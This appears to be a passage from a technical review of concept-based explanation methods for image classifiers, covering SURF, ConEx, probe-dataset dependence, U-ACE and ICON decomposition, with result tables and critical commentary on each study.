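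The error from reconstruction can be large. Kůr and colleagues fitted several kinds of autoencoder to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts. With linear decoders, the contributions matched the reconstructed score to within 0.00002, but the reconstructed score of the predicted class differed from the original by about 6. If the other logits stayed the same, that difference would change the odds of the class by a factor of about 400. These autoencoders had to cover all 1,000 classes with at most 50 concepts, so the error may be smaller for ICE, which fits a separate set of concepts to each class.

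The upper bound was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the last layer and about a tenth of it before pooling, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the logits. A small reconstruction error therefore keeps the fidelity error small, but a large one doesn't necessarily make it large. The completeness error was harder to estimate because nobody can try every function. The best replacements the researchers found reduced the error by at most 9%, so most of it probably came from information missing from the concepts.

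With a non-linear decoder, the three ways of measuring a contribution gave different results. With 50 concepts, the contributions found by removing one concept at a time were off by up to 4.5, even when compared with the reconstructed score.

Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that none of these guarantees concerns the meaning of the concepts. Enough random directions would give a perfect result, as with the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues.

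### SURF: adding up the explanation as shown

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) argues that earlier evaluations made these methods look more faithful than they are. Many of those evaluations delete the most important concepts and record how far the score falls. But setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the score could fall because the altered input or activation is unlike anything the network normally processes.

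Other evaluations reconstruct the activation and pass it to the original last layer, as Zhang and colleagues do. Kumar and Ahuja object that readers can't do this reconstruction in their heads, so it doesn't test whether the displayed explanation leads to the prediction. This kind of evaluation also leaves out the importance scores shown to the reader, and the usual measures cover only the predicted or correct class.

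Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each displayed amount by its displayed importance and adds up the results:

estimated logit of class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ + bᵢ,

where αᵢₖ is the importance of concept k for class i and sᵢₖ is its amount. SURF then compares the estimates with the network's output in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference over all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1.

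As a check, the researchers built an explanation from the last layer itself. Each class had one concept, its weight vector, and the vector's length was the concept's importance. The error under SURF was zero, as it should be. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, the probability error rose to 0.862, while the reconstruction score from ICE remained perfect. This shows that the older measure can't detect wrong importances. The test is weaker evidence for SURF in general, because the perfect explanation had exactly the form that SURF assumes.

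The benchmark covers seven methods, with five concepts per class. Three are ICE, CRAFT and MCD. The other four are CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition; ConceptSHAP, which looks for directions that preserve the network's accuracy; HU-MCD, a version of MCD that works on image segments; and a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of object. "Same top class" is how often the explanation and the network rank the same class first.

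| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. A fully random explanation of the same network, with one concept per class, had a logit error of 3.17, so the first four methods were slightly worse than random by that measure. Yet ICE nearly always ranked the right class first, which is possible even with a probability error of 0.628. For example, the network might give a class a probability of 0.95 while the explanation gives it 0.32 and spreads the rest over many other classes.

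The likely cause is that most of these methods learn each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. To estimate the logit of "chair" for a picture of a piano, ICE has to describe the piano with chair concepts, which fit it badly. The sparse autoencoder avoids this because all classes share its 505 concepts. In MCD and HU-MCD, each concept is a subspace that can have several dimensions, so five concepts can retain more of an activation than five single directions.

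Asking for more concepts didn't solve the problem. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved further but soon levelled off.

The ranking also depends on the task. For a network that predicts face attributes, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the network's answers and the sparse autoencoder reproduced 81.9%. For a network that estimates age, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average. That is smaller than the network's own average error of 5.14 years, but large for an explanation of that estimate.

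### Whether the guarantee and the benchmark conflict

Kůr and colleagues prove that contributions can add up exactly to the reconstructed score. Kumar and Ahuja find a large discrepancy, but their benchmark compares the contributions with the original score, so both results can be right.

For ICE at the last layer, the two papers can even be evaluating the same sum. If the importance of concept k is its class weight, pₖ · w, then

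Σₖ sₖ (pₖ · w) = (Σₖ sₖ pₖ) · w,

and the right-hand side is the logit of the reconstructed activation, apart from the constant. SURF's logit error is then a version of the fidelity error, averaged over all classes with absolute differences instead of squares. A large error implies a large reconstruction error somewhere, which agrees with the explanation about chairs and pianos. The objection that readers can't follow the reconstruction also loses its force here, because the decoder and the last layer collapse into one weight per concept.

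This equivalence depends on which importances the benchmark used. Kumar and Ahuja say in their supplement that they computed ICE's importances with "the TCAV method". Zhang and colleagues use almost the same phrase for the average directional derivative, which at the last layer equals pₖ · w. If the benchmark used TCAV's sign count instead, every importance would be 0 or 1 at this layer, and some of ICE's error would come from the benchmark.

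MCD's decomposition is also exact, but only if it includes a remainder for everything outside its concepts. The benchmark sets this remainder to zero because a reader can't interpret it. This tests the named concepts fairly, but the results don't contradict MCD's claim about the whole decomposition.

The more substantial disagreement is about which class scores an explanation should reproduce. An explanation can show which parts of a picture support "bedroom" even if it estimates the "kitchen" score poorly. But explaining why the network chose "bedroom" over "kitchen" requires good estimates of both scores, and this is the explanation most people want when a classifier makes a mistake. For that purpose, I think SURF is the better measure, and learning concepts separately for each class, as ICE and CRAFT do, is a weakness. However, SURF applies only to the last layer, and it doesn't test the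 concepts' names or whether people can recognise the concepts.

### ConEx: from concepts back to heatmaps

Elisha and colleagues use concepts to improve heatmaps. Their method, ConEx, needs no human labels, but it names concepts before finding them, rather than after. GPT-4o, a language model, first lists attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model, then searches the pictures for them. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's pictures and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

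After computing a direction for each concept from the segments, ConEx builds the heatmap in three steps:

1. Average the direction over locations to get one weight per channel, and use these weights to combine the picture's channel maps into a map of where the concept appears.
2. Multiply this map by a relevance map for the class. The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.
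3. Blank out the concept's region, measure the relative fall in the class probability, and use it as the concept's weight when adding the maps together.

A location is therefore bright only if the concept is present there and the location matters for the class. The separate maps show which concept is responsible, but their values, unlike those in CAM or Interpretable Basis Decomposition, do not add up to the logit because presence is multiplied by relevance.

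Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by revealing or deleting pixels in order of importance. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for revealing pixels (higher is better), against 58.0 for the best rival and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. For deleting pixels (lower is better), the scores were 8.5, 9.5 and 12.7, respectively. ConEx's advantage over the best rival is small. Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion apply to this test and to the concept weights in step 3.

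A second test used FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds that measures how important each body part is by changing it in controlled ways. ConEx again did best, scoring 0.64 for correctness against 0.61 for the next method. The researchers supplied the body parts as concepts, so the result supports how ConEx draws heatmaps but does not test how it finds concepts.

The best evidence on whether people can recognize these concepts is a study in which 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. ConEx has an advantage in this test because its concepts start as phrases that people already use, but this also limits what it can find. If GPT-4o doesn't list "jersey" as an attribute of basketball, ConEx can't report that the network relies on jerseys, whereas ACE found them without being given the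 word.

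## Changing the probe dataset: an experiment with ADE20k and Pascal

ACE and ConEx can report different concepts for the same class because they search for concepts in different ways. A single method can also give different explanations of one network if the probe dataset changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (CVPR 2023). They explained one scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with the ADE20k pictures from Broden and once with the Pascal pictures. The classifier's weights stayed the same, so any change in the explanation came from the probe dataset or from chance.

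The experiment compared three kinds of explanation: the regression on human labels that produced the 37-concept bedroom explanation, Network Dissection's unit labels, and TCAV's concept directions.

### One classifier, two explanations

The regression penalises large coefficients so that each explanation uses few concepts. The table shows the concepts with the largest coefficients for five of the ten scenes the researchers picked at random.

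| Scene | ADE20k | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

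The same classifier seems to recognise hockey arenas by toys and roads when explained with Pascal, but by the things a hockey arena contains when explained with ADE20k. This regression never uses the network's activations, so its results can change more with the pictures than those of the other two methods.

Network Dissection does use the activations, but its labels changed too. In the last hidden layer, 123 units passed its threshold with both datasets. Of these, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix.

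| Unit | ADE20k label | Pascal label | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Both counts depend on what qualifies as "very different". The researchers treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but the appendix lists "car" and "bus" among the radical disagreements.

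In most of the disagreements, at least one label was weak. None of the 69 pairs in the appendix has an IoU of 0.1 or more with both datasets. Only three of the 123 units reach 0.1 with both, and each of them keeps the same label (car, water and sofa). Three units are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the threshold of 0.04 admits many labels that would change with a different probe dataset. A high IoU with one dataset doesn't guarantee a stable label, though, because unit 257 matches "bus" very well in Pascal but is labelled "tent" in ADE20k.

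A unit might also respond to both concepts, in which case both labels would be partly right. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed each unit's IoU for the other dataset's label and found that only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts in the same dataset. They conclude that such units don't explain the disagreement.

This check appears to have a flaw, because the two datasets use different words for the same thing. ADE20k has "autobus" where Pascal has "bus", and "plane" where Pascal has "airplane". All nine disputed units labelled "bus" with Pascal have an IoU of 0.0 for "bus" in ADE20k, and all four "airplane" units have 0.0 for "airplane", probably because ADE20k has no pixels under those names. If so, the check could not have found a match. Unit 257 may well respond to the few buses in ADE20k.

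For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions learned from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 fairly common concepts. The underlying classifiers worked well, with a mean area under the ROC curve of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, according to the accompanying table. The text gives the average as 0.078, but this is probably the median, since the 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078. "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock" the lowest, at −0.024.

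These numbers are very low. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "chair" directions, at 0.034, are no more alike than random ones.

Two accurate classifiers for the same concept can have very different directions if the concept correlates with other features differently in their datasets. Suppose chairs raise unit 1 in both datasets, but pictures with chairs tend to have a high value for unit 2 in the first dataset and a low one in the second. The classifiers might then learn the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, and each could work well on its own dataset. If the directions are scaled to length 1, a class with weights (1, 2) has sensitivities of 2.12 and −0.71 along them. At a linear last layer, the TCAV score would be 1 with the first dataset and 0 with the second.

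Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compute the TCAV scores themselves or test each classifier on the other dataset's pictures. Testing the classifiers this way would show whether the directions detect the same concept even though they point different ways.

### Base rates, company and vocabulary

The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain concepts in different proportions. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures (about 100).

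A penalised regression shows how this can matter. Suppose that a concept appears in a share p of the pictures, that it is unrelated to the other concepts, and that it truly raises a class score by b. A least-squares regression that charges λ per unit of coefficient estimates the effect as

b − λ/(p(1 − p)),

or as zero if this is negative. With b = 1 and λ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.91 at Pascal's rate for dogs and 0 at ADE20k's. The concept has the same effect on the network in both cases, but only one explanation mentions it. The regression in the experiment is logistic, so the numbers would differ, but rare concepts lose out for the same reason.

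Rarity also affects unit labels. If buses fill only 0.02% of the pixels, Network Dissection still marks 0.5% of the pixels even for a unit that detects buses perfectly, so the unit's IoU can't exceed 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The unit can then get the label of another concept found in the remaining marked pixels. This might be how unit 257 got the label "tent".

But base rates can't fully explain the differences between the explanations. Chairs have similar rates in the two datasets (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal), yet only the ADE20k explanation of the legislative chamber includes "chair", and the two chair directions are almost perpendicular. The rarity of dogs in ADE20k explains why its explanation of the corn field omits "dog", but not why the Pascal explanation includes it.

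The rest probably depends on which objects appear together in each dataset. In the sample pictures Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at, Pascal's bedrooms tended to show a person or animal on a bed with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's showed whole rooms. Pascal's tree farms had people in them, unlike ADE20k's. A classifier for "bed" can therefore rely on bedside lamps in ADE20k and on sleeping cats in Pascal.

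### Separating chance from the change of dataset

Explanations learned from two random halves of ADE20k would also differ somewhat. The experiment doesn't measure that difference, so it can't show how much of the disagreement between the ADE20k and Pascal explanations comes from chance. For a concept that occurs in 1% of the pictures, the Pascal classifier had only about 60 positive training examples, and directions learned from so few examples are noisy.

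In newer work, Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of a concept's direction falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used to learn it. This result applies to repeated samples from one fixed source, so more random examples would make the ADE20k and Pascal directions for "chair" each more stable, but would not bring them closer together.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) do the same for unit labels in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They draw 100 new datasets from the original pictures, allowing repeats, and label the unit again each time. They then report a set of labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which also produced abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest that Network Dissection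 benefits from using the concept's location in each picture.

Their theory shows how strongly rarity increases the noise. One way to score a label is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the unit responds more strongly to a random picture with the concept than to one without it. If n pictures contain the concept at rate ρ, the measured score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

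of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For "dog", with δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.04 in Pascal and 0.14 in ADE20k, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many pictures. In simulations with a concept present in one input in a thousand, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors in every case, but a stable score can still be a poor one, and accuracy was among the scores that failed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

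These margins assume that the pictures are a random sample from the population of interest. They account for variation between samples of ADE20k, but not for differences between ADE20k and Pascal. A unit could therefore receive the label "tent" in all 100 ADE20k runs and "bus" in all 100 Pascal runs. Comparing two halves of each dataset, as well as the two datasets with each other, would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling and how much from the choice of dataset.

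### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network detects beds and infers the bedroom from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. To measure how hard each concept is to learn, they trained a linear classifier for it on the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For the scenes, they used the results of the scene classifier.

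Their measure is normalised average precision. Ordinary average precision favours common concepts, so the normalised version treats every concept as though it appeared in one picture in 365, as a scene class does. This is a harsh standard. For example, if a classifier finds 80% of beds and wrongly detects a bed in 1% of the other pictures, 90% of its detections are correct when a tenth of the pictures contain beds, but only 18% are correct when one in 365 does.

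The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the CUB bird pictures, with a base rate of one in 200, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The researchers then took ten random scenes and the five concepts with the largest coefficients in each scene's Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

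The comparison favours the scenes. All the network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, on a dataset built for that purpose, while each concept was learned only by a linear classifier on fixed features. The researchers also tried features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, but this doesn't remove the scenes' other advantages. A scene also fills the picture, while a concept may be a small object in it.

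Even if the comparison were fair, the inference would not hold in general. For example, a network might have detectors for ten bathroom fixtures, each of which appears in half of all bathroom pictures, independently of the others, and never elsewhere. Each detector misses its fixture 40% of the time but never gives a false positive, and the network classifies a picture as a bathroom whenever at least one detector responds. A given detector responds in 30% of bathroom pictures, so the network recognises 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% of bathrooms, but it detects only 60% of the toilets. The network uses only these concepts to classify bathrooms, even though they are much harder to detect than the class.

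Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation, though not a sufficient one. The example shows that it isn't necessary in the relative sense they propose. Their own results also suggest that the rule would sometimes keep the wrong concepts:

| Scene | Easier than the scene | Harder than the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Art gallery (27.4%) | binder (42.6%) | drawing (10.8%), painting (10.5%), frame (2.5%), sculpture (0.7%) |
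| Indoor store (20.4%) | shanties (72.5%) | patty (18.5%), bookcase (13.5%), shelf (4.2%), cup (1.3%) |

Applied here, the rule would explain art galleries by binders and indoor stores by shanties, and discard paintings and shelves.

Low learnability still justifies caution, but for a simpler reason than the one the researchers give. A classifier that detects sculptures at 0.7% has probably not found a direction for "sculpture", so the label is doubtful in any explanation that uses this direction, whatever the network does. This problem depends on how good the concept classifier is, and it would be just as serious if art galleries were even harder to recognise.

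### A study with 125 people

An explanation also has to be usable. The bedroom explanation has 37 concepts, which is a lot for a reader to keep track of, and Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts people can handle.

Each participant saw a picture and a list of concepts and ticked those that were present. The page used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the participant then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. The researchers included only pictures for which the correct ticks would give the classifier's answer the highest score. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. Participants normally saw ten pictures, but those with 32 concepts saw only five because ten took too long.

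| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so some of the decline may reflect haste. "Concepts recognised" is recall, which doesn't penalise wrong ticks, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%.

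The researchers conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example pictures for predicting the classifier, but the result is also compatible with a useful advantage. The standard deviations are 23.9 points with 8 concepts and 30.2 with examples. If they describe differences between participants, the gap of 4.8 points has a standard error of about 7.7, and the true advantage could be anywhere from −10 to 20 points. The two accuracies are also measured differently. With example pictures, participants chose the answer themselves, while the reported accuracy for concepts is based on the scene that scored highest given the participant's ticks.

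All four groups did far better than the 25% expected from guessing, but fell far short of 100%. The concept groups would have reached 100% by ticking every concept correctly, so their errors came from recognising the concepts incorrectly. A method that computes concept scores from the activations would spare people this task, but they would still need to recognise the concepts to check the scores.

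The paper's best-known recommendation, to use no more than 32 concepts, rests mainly on a second task in which participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each version matched the classifier. Of the participants, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. This is good evidence that most people without much knowledge of machine learning want fairly short explanations.

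The study is weaker evidence for a limit at 32 concepts. The first task included no list longer than 32, so it could not show that performance gets worse beyond that length, and prediction accuracy hardly changed within the range tested. Preferences also depend on how much accuracy each additional concept adds, which will differ for other classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for faults in a model may accept more complexity than these participants did.

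Replacing the participants with language models, as *ConSim* (2025) does, is a cheap way to test longer lists. The paper presents this as an approximation that can motivate studies with people but not replace them. Its concept sets can contain 500 concepts, but even the language models are given only those above a minimum importance.

### Choosing pictures like the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues' first remedy is to choose a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They measure the resemblance by replacing the network's last layer with a new one trained to reproduce the original predictions on the probe pictures. The new layer matched 63.7% of the original predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The figure was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model trained on CUB and tested on other CUB pictures.

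This figure is better understood as an estimate of how much the probe pictures reveal. They describe it as a strict upper bound on how much of the model a concept explanation can account for, but the erased layer was itself linear and would have matched 100%. The new layer falls short because it can't learn the weights for "hockey arena" from a dataset with hardly any pictures that the classifier labels as hockey arenas. By this measure, the ADE20k explanations deserve more trust than the Pascal ones, and the ADE20k list for the hockey arena also looks more sensible.

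The advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels, and labelling part of the training data for every new network would remove the main convenience of a separate probe dataset. The best probe dataset also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a scene classifier will behave on security camera photographs should examine it on such photographs, even if the training data contained none.

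A probe dataset that closely matches the training data can't separate concepts that always occur together in that data, such as "red" and "triangle" in one version of Elements, because it excludes pictures that show one concept without the other.

### U-ACE: admitting uncertainty about a concept

The second remedy leaves the pictures alone and changes the calculation. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, argue that a method should not report a confident importance for a concept that it can't measure. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE), works in three steps:

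1. For each concept k, use CLIP to measure how well every probe picture matches the concept's name. Then search the network's activations for a direction whose values follow CLIP's as closely as possible. The cosine similarity between the two lists of values, cos αₖ, shows how well the network encodes the concept.
2. Give each picture a concept score and a margin of error. If its similarity to the name in CLIP is cos θₖ, the score is cos θₖ · cos αₖ and the margin is sin θₖ · sin αₖ.
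3. Fit a linear regression from the concept scores to the class logit, with a prior that pulls each weight towards zero. The pull is stronger for concepts with a larger average margin.

For example, suppose a picture's similarity to a concept is 0.3. The score is 0.27 and the margin 0.42 if the network encodes the concept well (cos αₖ = 0.9), but 0.06 and 0.93 if it encodes the concept badly (cos αₖ = 0.2). With margins like these throughout the dataset, the prior variance for a badly encoded concept's weight would be about a fifth of that for a well encoded one. Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by each weight divided by its standard deviation, which the regression also returns.

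They demonstrate this with a network that sorts plain coloured pictures into two classes, red or green in one and blue or white in the other. All four colours were equally common in training, so red and green should matter equally for the first class. When they removed red or green from the probe dataset, most methods gave the missing colour the wrong importance. Depending on the pictures, a user would have concluded that red mattered more than green or the reverse. U-ACE reported such a large uncertainty for the missing colour that the difference was no longer significant.

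Piratla and colleagues also repeated the ADE20k and Pascal experiment, covering 50 scenes and about 730 concepts, with a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They ranked the concepts for each scene, divided each rank by the number of concepts, and averaged how far the important concepts moved in the ranking when the dataset changed. They also measured how much each method's scores differed from those of a regression on human labels, for that regression's top 20 concepts.

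| Method | Shift between datasets | Distance from human-label regression, ADE20k | The same, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on human labels | 0.41 | – | – |
| TCAV | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Adapted label-free bottleneck | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Adapted post-hoc bottleneck | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

This confirms the original finding with a different measure and extends it to TCAV's importance scores. Between two unrelated rankings, a concept's position would differ by a third of the ranking's length on average, and by half for concepts at the very top of one of them. TCAV's 0.41 is within that range, so its two rankings had little or nothing in common. U-ACE's 0.19 is clearly better, but an important concept still moved by about 140 places out of 730.

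The two bottleneck methods also take their concepts from CLIP, so CLIP alone doesn't explain U-ACE's advantage over them. U-ACE's treatment of uncertainty probably explains it. However, a small shift is not evidence that a ranking is right, since a method that always listed the concepts alphabetically would have a shift of zero. Pulling uncertain weights towards zero also makes explanations more alike.

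The regression on human labels is a poor standard for the quality that the last two columns are meant to measure. Its scores shift by 0.41 between datasets, as much as TCAV's, and, like the regression behind the hockey arena, it only imitates the network. Agreement with it shows that U-ACE can recover similar concepts without human labels, but not that the network uses them.

A test with ImageNet gives better evidence. Piratla and colleagues chose 40 classes for which annotators had already identified a misleading feature, such as a door in pictures of doormats. They gave each method 2,020 candidate words. U-ACE placed the known feature among its top ten concepts for 25 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for the two bottleneck methods. It placed the feature among its top 50 for 36 classes, compared with 29 and 31. The researchers measured whether the known feature appeared but not how many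 of the other listed concepts were wrong, which they illustrate with only a few examples. They also did not study users, so it is unclear whether people would interpret the reported uncertainty correctly.

U-ACE replaces dependence on the probe dataset with dependence on CLIP, so a concept that CLIP represents wrongly will have a misleading score in every probe dataset. U-ACE's margin reflects how well the network's activations follow CLIP, not whether CLIP is right. Piratla and colleagues leave that uncertainty to future work. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists the choice of pictures among the reasons concept scores are unstable, along with the tendency of a concept's score to absorb the influence of concepts that occur with it.

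## ICON decomposition: auditing a model when concepts are correlated

A concept that a network ignores can still get a high score if it tends to occur with one the network uses. Suppose a layer of a skin-cancer classifier varies only with m, whether the picture shows the rim of a microscope lens, and m has a correlation of 0.6 with t, whether the picture has a timestamp. A regression on t alone explains 0.6² = 36% of the layer's variance, but adding t to a regression that already includes m explains nothing more. A concept classifier for timestamps would also do better than chance on this layer.

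This is a serious problem for audits that check a network for shortcuts before deployment. Shortcuts are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Medical datasets often have dozens of correlated labels, so scoring them one at a time can produce a long list of suspected shortcuts, most of them false positives.

*ICON decomposition*, from August 2026, scores all the concepts together. ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, estimates the share of a layer's variance that each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. The outcome is the correct answer the network learned to predict, such as "melanoma". ICON includes it because it can stand in for genuine signs of disease that nobody has labelled. ICON also reports the share of variance that the concepts and the outcome together don't explain. This share describes a layer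 over a whole dataset, whereas the residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition describes a single prediction.

### From a layer to shares of its variance

The method needs a trained network and an auditing dataset, which is another name for the probe dataset. It works as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations in a table H and the concept labels in a table C, with the outcome as an extra column. Rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
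2. Find weights u for the units and v for the concepts, each of length 1, so that Hu and Cv have the largest possible covariance. This is partial least squares (PLS). It pairs a component of the layer, Hu, with the mixture of concepts that varies most closely with it.
3. Subtract from H what Hu accounts for and from C what Cv accounts for, and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
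4. For each component, rank the concepts by their squared weights in v. Regress Hu on the concepts, adding them one at a time in this order, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
5. Convert these credits into shares of the whole layer's variance and add them up over the components.

The importance of concept k is therefore

Imp(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H),

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that concept k adds in component i, and ‖γᵢ‖² converts variance in the component into variance in the layer. The importances and the unexplained share always add up to 1. In the opening example, the layer's covariances with m and t are 1 and 0.6, so PLS gives them weights of 0.86 and 0.51. The lens goes first and explains everything, and the timestamp gets 0.

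Step 4 involves a choice, because the data can't show which of two correlated concepts owns the variance they share. Suppose a layer has a single unit that computes m + t, so both concepts matter equally. Either one alone explains 80% of the variance, and adding the other explains the remaining 20%. The usual rules divide this very differently:

| Rule | m | t | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone (marginal R²) | 80% | 80% | – |
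| Only what each adds to the other (partial R²) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Under ICON's rule, small random differences in the sample decide which of the two gets the 80%. The researchers describe the rule as a convention suited to screening, because it reduces false positives. However, it can make a second real cause look minor.

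### Ninety simulated networks

The researchers compared the scores with a known answer using ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of coloured shapes. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 affect the image. Two of the 15 also affect the outcome, like a shortcut such as sex or scanner might. Another 60 affect neither the image nor the outcome, but each correlates with one of the 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The genuine signal has no label, so every method has to find it through the outcome.

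To define a concept's true importance, the researchers intervene to set the concept to each of its values, take the layer's average activation for each value, and divide the variance of these averages by the layer's total variance. They trained 90 networks, covering six causal scenarios, five layer widths and three random starts, and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 pictures. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.34 means that the method assigned 34% of the importance to the wrong concepts.

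| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

The importance that linear concept classifiers gave to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6. With ICON, that importance grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

Partial R² also resists correlations, since it measures only what a concept adds to all the others, but its estimates are noisy. It gave even uncorrelated irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did. In the second-to-last layer, it needed about 5,000 pictures to match ICON's error, which levelled off at about 250 pictures. Much of ICON's advantage over ordinary regression is therefore that it needs fewer labelled examples. This is valuable in medicine, where often only a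 few hundred are available.

The simulation favors ICON in two ways. First, it defines the ground truth as a share of variance, which ICON estimates and TCAV doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that part of the error of TCAV and the concept classifiers reflects this difference in scale. Second, the attributes that truly affect the image are independent of one another, so the simulation doesn't test the case in the table of rules where two correlated concepts both matter.

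### A microscope lens in melanoma pictures

The skin-cancer test used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs. The researchers removed the pictures with a real microscope lens, then trained ten VGG-16 classifiers with an artificial lens inserted into 0% to 90% of the melanoma training pictures.

As the percentage rose, the accuracy that a network gained from the lens grew to 7.0 percentage points, and ICON's importance for the lens at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. These importance values are shares of the variance that ICON could explain, divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses.

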